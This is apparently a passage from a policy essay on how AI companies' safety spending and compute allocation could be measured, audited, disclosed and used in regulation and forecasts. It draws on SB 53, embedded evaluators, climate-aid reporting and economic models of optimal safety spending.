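The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use, so that its logs can be checked against its hardware. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its logs account for 30.2 million and estimated idle time for 2.4 million, 1.0 million are unexplained. That is only 3% of the total, but if the company devotes 4% of its compute to safety research, the unexplained hours equal about three quarters of its whole safety figure.

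Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would give the allocation, explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

A sample of 30 projects can reveal widespread misclassification but not slight misclassification. If three of the 30 turn out to be capabilities work, the best estimate is that 10% of the category's compute is misclassified, but the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. If all 30 are correct, the share could still be almost 10%. A year of fortnightly samples would narrow this range, but not as much as sampling 780 different projects would, because the largest projects would keep reappearing.

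The sample can also reveal only one kind of error, capabilities work that the company has classified as non-capabilities. This is the error that matters for slowing AI development, but the sample can't reveal safety work classified as capabilities. Anyone who wants an accurate safety figure should ask for a second sample, drawn from the capabilities category, just as someone counting government spending should sample the grants left out of the count.

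The last step is the audit, which Lifland divides into two tasks. The auditor must check that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company has no other compute that it can't see. Financial auditors similarly check that recorded payments are correct and that none are missing. The second task is usually harder, but chips are easier to trace than most assets. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have very large amounts of it. An auditor can compare the logs with chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills.

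### How much error would remain

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to misreport. Their estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% is based on reasoning, not a trial at a real company, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal.

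A company faces less pressure when it is only contributing to a statistic. If nothing depends on whether safety's share is 5% or 7%, the basic version is probably good enough, and it would be much better than an unaudited figure. A legislator who later attached a penalty or subsidy to the share would need the stronger version.

Agreements between rival states would require stronger checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that checking only broad totals, such as the split between training and inference, would not be enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers verification in data centres possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would combine special-purpose hardware with a data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse confidential records without revealing them. An annual spending statistic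 can be produced without this technology.

### The penalty for a false figure

An audit is more effective when the company has something to lose. In the United States, a company could publish its spending figure in a voluntary post, in the safety framework that California requires, or in a securities filing.

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar regulatory frameworks in New York and Illinois.

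| Channel | Possible penalty for a false figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary post | Damage to reputation, and sometimes action under general consumer or investor protection law | The company chooses what to publish and when to stop |
| SB 53 framework | Up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought by California's attorney general | A spending figure may fall outside the statements that the law covers |
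| Securities filing | Investor lawsuits, regulatory action and, for executives who knowingly certify false reports, criminal charges | The company can leave out anything that isn't important to investors |

The maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million is small for a leading lab. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at the rate of its third-quarter 2026 revenue. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could argue that a safety budget is not a statement about risk. It would have a weaker defense if its framework promised a yearly safety spending figure calculated by a stated method, because failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation.

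Securities law is stricter and already covers some voluntary posts. A listed company can be liable for a false statement on its website if the statement was important to investors and the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This has applied to Anthropic's blog as well as its filings since the company listed in November 2026. But even in a filing, a safety share would probably appear in management's commentary, which the financial auditor reads for consistency but does not audit.

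Dean and Larsen recommend starting with the SB 53 framework and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. That order makes sense because a company could add a figure to its framework now, while a new accounting requirement would take years. They also expect liability to improve the figures before any audit, since a chief executive who could be punished for an error will want staff to check the figures first.

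No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a company to disclose what it spends on safety. SB 53 requires companies to describe their risk management and report serious incidents, but not to disclose their budgets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used for training, which is neither a spending figure nor specific to safety. American securities rules require listed companies to report R&D expense, but not how much of it is for safety.

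Even when companies have to measure something for a regulator, the public may never see the result. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that companies know how much compute they use to train their models because they need the figure for regulatory reporting, but leading developers don't publish it. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and about half of the models in the dataset Ritchie describes have no estimate. A law on safety spending would therefore have to require companies to publish their figures as well as measure them.

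### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started to receive this access by mid-October and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

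As announced, the plan covers compute but not salaries or total safety spending. When Anthropic published its estimate that safety work used 6% of research compute, it said the evaluators would monitor key metrics "such as the ones in this piece", which include the allocation of compute. An evaluator could therefore check the 6% against the logs.

The public may not see the result of such a check. Anthropic cites commercial sensitivity as a reason for showing compute and training information to evaluators instead of publishing it. Evaluators are to share their evidence and conclusions about risk, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should be able to access or how they should report. Publishing one sentence that confirms or corrects the 6% figure would be a good test of the arrangement and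 would reveal little that Anthropic hasn't already disclosed.

### The White House deadline

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX also promised to hire auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee oversees the whole process.

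On 3 December, the White House announced the accord's first deadlines. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board review by that day. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

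These audits don't cover spending. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor's task is "to monitor model safety". A company could pass with a very small safety budget if its controls worked, or fail despite a very large one. But the auditors will probably need computing logs to check whether monitoring is running where the company claims, and classifying the same logs by purpose would add only modestly to their work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation, so the scope of these audits may still change.

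Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A spending audit would be easier in this respect, because counting chip-hours and salaries doesn't get harder when a model becomes more capable, although classifying the work might.

### What happened with climate aid

Governments have reported spending by purpose for more than 25 years. In 1998 the OECD introduced the Rio markers, named after the 1992 Rio environmental conventions, to track aid for climate and other environmental goals. Each donor government scores its own projects. A project gets a 2 if climate is a principal objective, a 1 if it is a significant objective but not the main reason for the project, and a 0 if it is not an objective.

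The middle score, 1, works like the dual-purpose tier in a safety budget, and it causes most of the problems. The marker applies to the whole project, so it doesn't show how much of the money is for climate. Donors choose what percentage of a project's funding to count when they report their climate finance to the United Nations. For projects with the middle score, the European Commission has counted 40%, Germany 50% and Japan 100%. With these percentages, a donor with $200 million of projects scoring 2 and $800 million scoring 1 could report $520 million, $600 million or $1 billion.

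Independent reviews have found widespread over-reporting. In 2011 Axel and Katharina Michaelowa found that donors had wrongly marked many projects as climate aid, and that domestic politics influenced how they reported. In 2021 the aid organisation CARE examined 112 projects that donors had counted as helping poor countries adapt to climate change, and concluded that 42% of the reported money didn't belong in the total. CARE campaigns for more climate aid and had to make its own judgements about each project, so the exact percentage is open to dispute. Even so, CARE's figure is more than twice the 18% that American auditors found in the nanotechnology programme.

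Donors have promised large sums in climate finance, and applying the Rio markers generously makes those promises easier to keep. They have this incentive even though no donor is fined for missing a Rio marker target. AI companies would have much the same incentive to be generous in what they count as safety spending if customers, employees or legislators began to compare the share each company spends on safety.

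The Rio markers are much easier to check than current AI reporting because the OECD publishes the data project by project. Reviewers could therefore mark the projects again and show where the total was wrong. When a company publishes only a percentage, critics have nothing to re-examine, which is the best argument for the sampled project descriptions in Dean and Larsen's plan.

### Objections to disclosure

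Companies object that spending and compute figures are trade secrets. Disclosing them every two weeks could help competitors. If the share of a lab's compute used for capabilities research jumped from 50% to 70%, a rival might guess that a large training run had begun. An annual average published six months late would hide the timing and still be useful to a funder or legislator.

A regulator can also combine figures across companies. If it published one total for six labs, each lab could subtract its own figure but would learn only the sum for the other five. This protects companies less well if one of them accounts for most of the total. A combined total also hides which company has the lowest share, which is probably what the public would most like to know.

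Another option is to show the full figures only to an auditor. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification, which is right if the purpose is to enforce an agreement between labs. But an unpublished figure is of little use for measuring safety spending. Anthropic has already published a safety share and detailed accounts, so the secrecy objection seems weak for a yearly figure, though strong for fortnightly ones.

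Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.03% of what Anthropic is likely to spend on compute and infrastructure in 2026. Companies also need most of the logs for their own planning. The cost would be a much heavier burden for a developer with 30 employees, but a revenue threshold like SB 53's would exempt such a developer.

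A harder problem is who pays the auditor. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that one METR investigation used $400,000 worth of AI model credits that OpenAI had paid for. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation, and Anthropic admits there is no settled system for funding it. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but they work under professional standards and can lose their licences.

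Accreditation could bring AI auditors closer to that position. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. The US Energy Department's rules for voluntary emissions reports, published on eCFR, are an older model. A report counts as independently verified only if accredited professionals check it and the lead verifier has managed such work before. If every large developer also paid into a pooled audit fund according to its revenue, that would further weaken the tie between an auditor and any one company.

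The most serious objection is that once people reward companies for a high figure, companies will relabel projects to raise it, making the figure less informative. Experience with climate aid suggests this will happen even without formal penalties.

Outsiders can't prevent relabelling, but they can see it if companies report reclassified work separately from new work. Suppose a company's reported safety spending rises from $60 million to $100 million, but $30 million of the increase is existing work moved into the safety category. Safety spending then grew by $10 million, or 17%, rather than 67%. The company would have to list the projects it had moved, and the auditor could check whether anything besides their label had changed.

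Keeping the ratio out of binding targets would also help, at least until several years of audited figures exist. Before then, nobody will know how much error is normal, and a company could meet a target more cheaply by relabelling existing spending than by doing more safety work. Some legislators will find this wait too long.

### A model reporting form

A company and a government agency could fill in the same short form. The figures below are invented.

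| Item ($ million unless stated) | AI company, 2027 | Research agency, fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage at which money is counted | Expenses | Outlays |
| All AI spending | 10,000 | 800 |
| AI research spending | 6,500 | 620 |
| Dedicated safety research, with likely range | 420 (380–470) | 45 (40–52) |
| Dual-purpose work | 900 | 60 |
| Safeguards | 350 | 5 |
| Compliance and security | 200 | 10 |
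| Safety money received from other organisations, included above | 0 | 8 |
| Safety money passed to other organisations, included above | 20 | 30 |
| Existing work moved into dedicated safety research since the last report | 60 | 0 |
| Research compute, in million H100-hours | 2,500 | 4 |
| Research compute for dedicated safety research, in million H100-hours | 140 | 0.5 |
| Project descriptions attached | 30 safety, 30 other | 30 safety, 30 other |
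| Who checked the figures, and against what | Outside auditor, against computing logs and payroll | National audit office, against grant and payment records |
| Where the form appears | Annual securities filing | Annual report to the legislature |

The written definitions and chip conversion ratios belong in an attachment, with one year's figures under both versions if either has changed.

In this example, dedicated safety research takes 6.5% of the company's research spending and 5.6% of its research compute. The $60 million that the company moved into its safety figure makes up a seventh of the total, so a reader comparing the figure with the previous year's should use $360 million. An analyst adding up forms from several organisations should subtract any money those organisations received from one another.

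A small agency may have no record of its compute. Its form would still be worth publishing with "not estimated" on those two lines.

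## Using spending ratios in policy and forecasts

Several researchers have proposed minimum or maximum spending shares for AI companies without waiting for audited figures. Economists and forecasters also use spending figures to estimate how much safety is worth paying for or how fast AI will develop. An error that makes the figures useless for one of these purposes may matter little for another.

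### Floors and caps

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors call on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. That third includes research on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence operations and biological threats, which narrower definitions of AI safety leave out.

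The invented company in the model reporting form could report a safety share of one third without changing any of its work, mostly by choosing its definitions. It spends $420 million of its $6,500 million research budget on dedicated safety research, or 6.5%. Counting dual-purpose work raises the share to 20%. Adding safeguards, compliance and security to both safety spending and the total raises it to 27%. Relabelling about $1.4 billion of capabilities research as product engineering would then shrink the total enough to bring the share to a third.

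The 2026 proposals set ratios as shares of compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. Auditors would check that the company publishes the research's code and outputs, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to judge whether the research is really about safety. The theory is that companies won't give capabilities research away to rivals. The two minimums leave at most 5% for everything else. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 7% of compute is idle, so the shares would have to exclude idle chips.

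Dean and Larsen prefer a cap of 15% on capabilities compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

ptd wants companies to devote 25% of compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 points come from assuming that danger doubles every five points. By ptd's account, the most damaging AI attack so far cost $3–6 billion, when the best public model scored 169. Another 36 points would multiply that by about 150, to $440–880 billion, and the Chernobyl disaster cost about $700 billion. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is inaccurate and that 25% is too low, but thinks companies might agree to it.

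| Proposal | Base | Could an auditor measure compliance? | How a company could comply without changing its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third for safety and ethical use | AI R&D budget | Only with agreed definitions of safety and of R&D | Relabel product work as safety, or capabilities research as product engineering |
| At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | All compute, probably excluding idle chips | Fairly well, because customer use and publication are easier to check than purpose | Sell compute to an affiliate that does its research, and publish experiments of little value to rivals |
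| At most 15% for capabilities | All compute | With detailed logs and extra auditing | Run research on another firm's chips, or classify it as non-capabilities work |
| At least 25% for safety by 205 points | Compute, either all of it or only research | Not until somebody chooses the base | Choose the base that gives the higher share, and count safeguards |

All four bases would at least grow with the company, unlike the base in OpenAI's 20% pledge, which was fixed at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

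A company subject to a floor on safety spending wants a broad definition of safety, while one subject to a cap on capabilities spending wants a narrow definition of capabilities. Rule-makers can counter both incentives by excluding doubtful work from safety under a floor and counting it as capabilities under a cap. Westover and Sheffield take this approach for caps. The drawback is that companies get no credit for dual-purpose work, even when it is useful.

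### How much safety is worth paying for

Where could a target come from, if not from nuclear plants? Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives one from the value that people place on their own lives. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar is worth as much to them as a dollar of consumption. At that point

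safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

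In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it rises. The baseline assumptions are that the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and that future generations' welfare has no weight. Jones finds that the best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

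| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend is lower if safety work is either less or more effective than in the baseline. If it is less effective, people get little for their money, and if it is more effective, a smaller sum removes most of the risk. Nobody has evidence on what spending a year's GDP on safety would achieve, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

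These results look too high on the model's own assumptions. With GDP per person at $85,000, spending 15.8% for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare one year's lost consumption with the benefit of ten years of spending. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. If the value at stake is three times as large, as when Jones counts one future generation, the best amount is about 2.5% of GDP. The case for spending 1% of GDP is therefore reasonable for people who care about future generations, but much weaker on self-interest alone than Jones suggests.

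Growiec and Prettner also reach a high figure, using a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they estimate the share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. That share is at least 10%, even when the risk is only about 1%. It is the most society would give up for complete safety, so it can't serve as a budget for research that might fail.

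### If current spending is wrong by a factor of ten

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put it at more than $310 billion a year, or 1% of American GDP. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a *New York Times* column, compares a similar figure with an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million in 2024, about 0.03% of that.

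If the true figure for 2024 was $1 billion, ten times the estimate, it would be 0.3% of $310 billion, which is 1% of American GDP. Even $10 billion would be only about 3%. Actual spending would therefore be far below 1% of GDP even if the estimate were a hundred times too low. But a tenfold error would undermine a claim that the world should spend 3,000 times more, because the multiple would fall to 300.

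The recommended amount doesn't depend on current spending, which isn't in Jones's formula. Current spending could matter indirectly if somebody replaced the assumed effectiveness with an estimate based on past safety work. If that work had cost at least five times as much as the records show, each dollar would have achieved at most a fifth as much, and by Jones's own arithmetic, the best spending in the baseline would drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

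### Who gives up the compute

A company that devotes more compute to safety has to take it from something else. Gan models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, its AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Research speed varies with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed by 29%. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of losing control of the AI in every later month. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise this risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

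Moving a unit of compute to safety from capabilities research reduces the risk by 25% more than moving it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate. But it also postpones the end of capabilities research, when the research chips can start serving customers. Once this delay is counted, risk in the baseline falls by 0.062 per unit of lost service if the compute comes from research and by 0.084 if it comes from customers, so the compute should come from customers.

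The answer changes when research takes more than about 64% of compute. One percentage point is a fiftieth of a 50% research share but only a sixty-fifth of a 65% share, so a company with more research compute loses less speed by giving up a point. The resulting delay falls from 0.11 months to 0.09. Above 64%, delay is so cheap that the compute should come from capabilities research, even if customers could later use every chip that this research frees. (Gan also has a threshold of 63.5% for the share of compute that customers can use after research ends, which is easy to confuse with this one.)

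Epoch AI's estimates of the research share range from about half to three quarters, which puts them on both sides of 64%. Gan uses the lower bound of 73% from Anthropic's 2026 accounts and concludes that the compute should come from capabilities research. That conclusion is fragile because the 73% also includes free users and everyday internal use.

Even an exact figure for the research share wouldn't settle the policy. If research speed responded much less to compute than the square root implies, the compute should come from capabilities research at almost any plausible share. The same is true if extra service is worth little to customers who already have plenty.

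Whether compute comes from customers or research also matters less than when it is used, if the regulator allows only a small loss of service (11.5% in the main case). Gan assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Taking compute only from customers, and using most of it early, lowers that to 51%. Allowing cuts to research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point, though the gain can reach 8.5 points if research takes 65% of compute and customers can't use the chips freed from research.

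### What a wrong share does to a forecast

Gan's square-root rule shows how an error in the accounts affects a forecast. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a lab uses 50% of its compute for research, but the true share is 73%:

true speed ÷ forecast speed = √(0.73 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 1.21

Research is about 21% faster than the forecaster thinks, so work forecast to take 12 months takes just under ten. In Gan's scenario, where total compute doubles every six months, the 18-month period would end after about 16 months.

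Because of the square root, the error in speed is smaller than the 46% error in compute. But the exponent of one half is also an assumption. Research would be 12% faster with an exponent of 0.3 and 46% faster with an exponent of 1, so forecasters should vary the exponent along with the share.

A constant error in a spending ratio may do little harm to a forecast. If a lab has always used 73% of its compute for research, its past progress already reflects that share, and a forecaster who extends the trend will get roughly the right answer. The forecast can go wrong if the share rises from 50% to 73% without the forecaster noticing, or if the forecaster compares two labs that define research differently.

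Forecasters also need to enter compute, prices and staff separately, because money combines all three. In this invented example, a lab's research budget doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $5 billion | $10 billion | 2.00 times |
| Spending on compute | $4 billion | $8 billion | 2.00 times |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.50 | 1.25 times |
| Chip-hours | 2.0 billion | 3.2 billion | 1.60 times |
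| Spending on researchers | $1 billion | $2 billion | 2.00 times |
| Cost per researcher | $1.0 million | $1.6 million | 1.60 times |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1.25 times |

A forecaster who applied the square-root rule to spending would expect research to speed up by 41%, while applying it to chip-hours gives 26%. Even 26% may be too high if 1,250 researchers can't design enough good experiments to use 60% more computing, or too low if AI agents design many of the experiments themselves. A single spending figure doesn't show how many good experiments the researchers and AI agents can design.

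The three inputs are also likely to change for different reasons. Chip-hours depend on factories and on orders placed a year or more earlier, prices depend on shortages, and the cost of a researcher can jump with the company's share price. Gan bases the estimate that compute doubles every six months partly on Anthropic's quarterly compute bill, which quadrupled to $5.56 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. But Gan warns that spending isn't the same as physical compute. If prices had risen by 25% over that year, Anthropic's compute would have doubled about every seven months.

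### Do inputs matter at all?

Some people doubt that spending and compute are worth regulating or even tracking, because they measure a company's effort rather than how much safer its models are. Jones's simulations support this view. In them, spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, so we can infer very little about the remaining risk from knowing that a lab spent $400 million on safety.

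Lifland and colleagues concede that compute shares are imperfect proxies for risk. Ideally, they would limit the risk itself, for example to less than 1% a month for an existential catastrophe, and have independent assessors judge each company. A company would then have a reason to choose a safer kind of AI even if it was ten times less efficient, whereas a minimum safety share does not reward that choice.

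But the results of safety work are hard to observe in time. Suppose one company runs a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe and another runs 2%. The first has an 89% chance of avoiding one for a year, and the second has a 78% chance. A year without a catastrophe would barely help assessors tell which company is safer, and if one happened, it would be too late to act on the information. They would have to rely on tests and judgement, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge makes their ideal rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. By contrast, assessors can learn from a company's computing logs within weeks that it has halved its safety research.

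Limits on AI development require figures on inputs such as compute and labour. Dean and Larsen point out that any policy that slows development must either reduce an input or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. Lifland adds that a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

The case for measuring inputs is therefore strong when the aim is to slow development, and weaker when the aim is to show that a model is safe. For judging safety, low figures are more informative than high ones, because a lab that spends almost nothing on safety has probably done little safety work, while a lab that spends a lot may have spent it badly. A regulator could investigate labs that spend a very low share on safety, but a high share is not a reason to skip testing the models.

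To test the model's predictions, Gan would need data on research compute, customer use and idle chips, capability progress, and how quickly particular safety work reduces assessed risk. Company logs could supply the compute figures, and benchmarks can track capabilities. There is no reliable measure yet of how much risk a piece of safety work removes, so researchers who want to settle this dispute would do well to start by developing one.

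### How accurate each figure has to be

| Use | Figure needed | Tolerable error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing that safety spending is far below 1% of American GDP | Total safety spending | A factor of ten | Both $1 billion and $10 billion are under 4% of $310 billion |
| Choosing where extra safety compute comes from | Research share of compute | About 14 percentage points for a lab at 50%, but only 4 for a lab at 60% | Gan's answer changes at about 64% |
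| Forecasting research speed | Research compute in chip-hours | About 10%, for an error of 5% in speed | The square root roughly halves small errors |
| Enforcing a floor of a third | Safety share of the research budget | About 1 percentage point, under a fixed definition | Definitions alone can move a company from 6.5% to 27% |
| Enforcing a cap of 15% | Capabilities share of all compute | About 1 percentage point | An error of 1 point allows 7% more compute, and an error of 6 points allows 40% more |

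Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6% even with robust auditing, which is a problem for the cap. If that means 6% of all compute, a company could report 15% while using 21%, and under the square-root rule its research would be 18% faster than at the cap. A regulator could set the cap at 9% to allow for the error, but an honest company would then have to cut its capabilities research by a further 40%.
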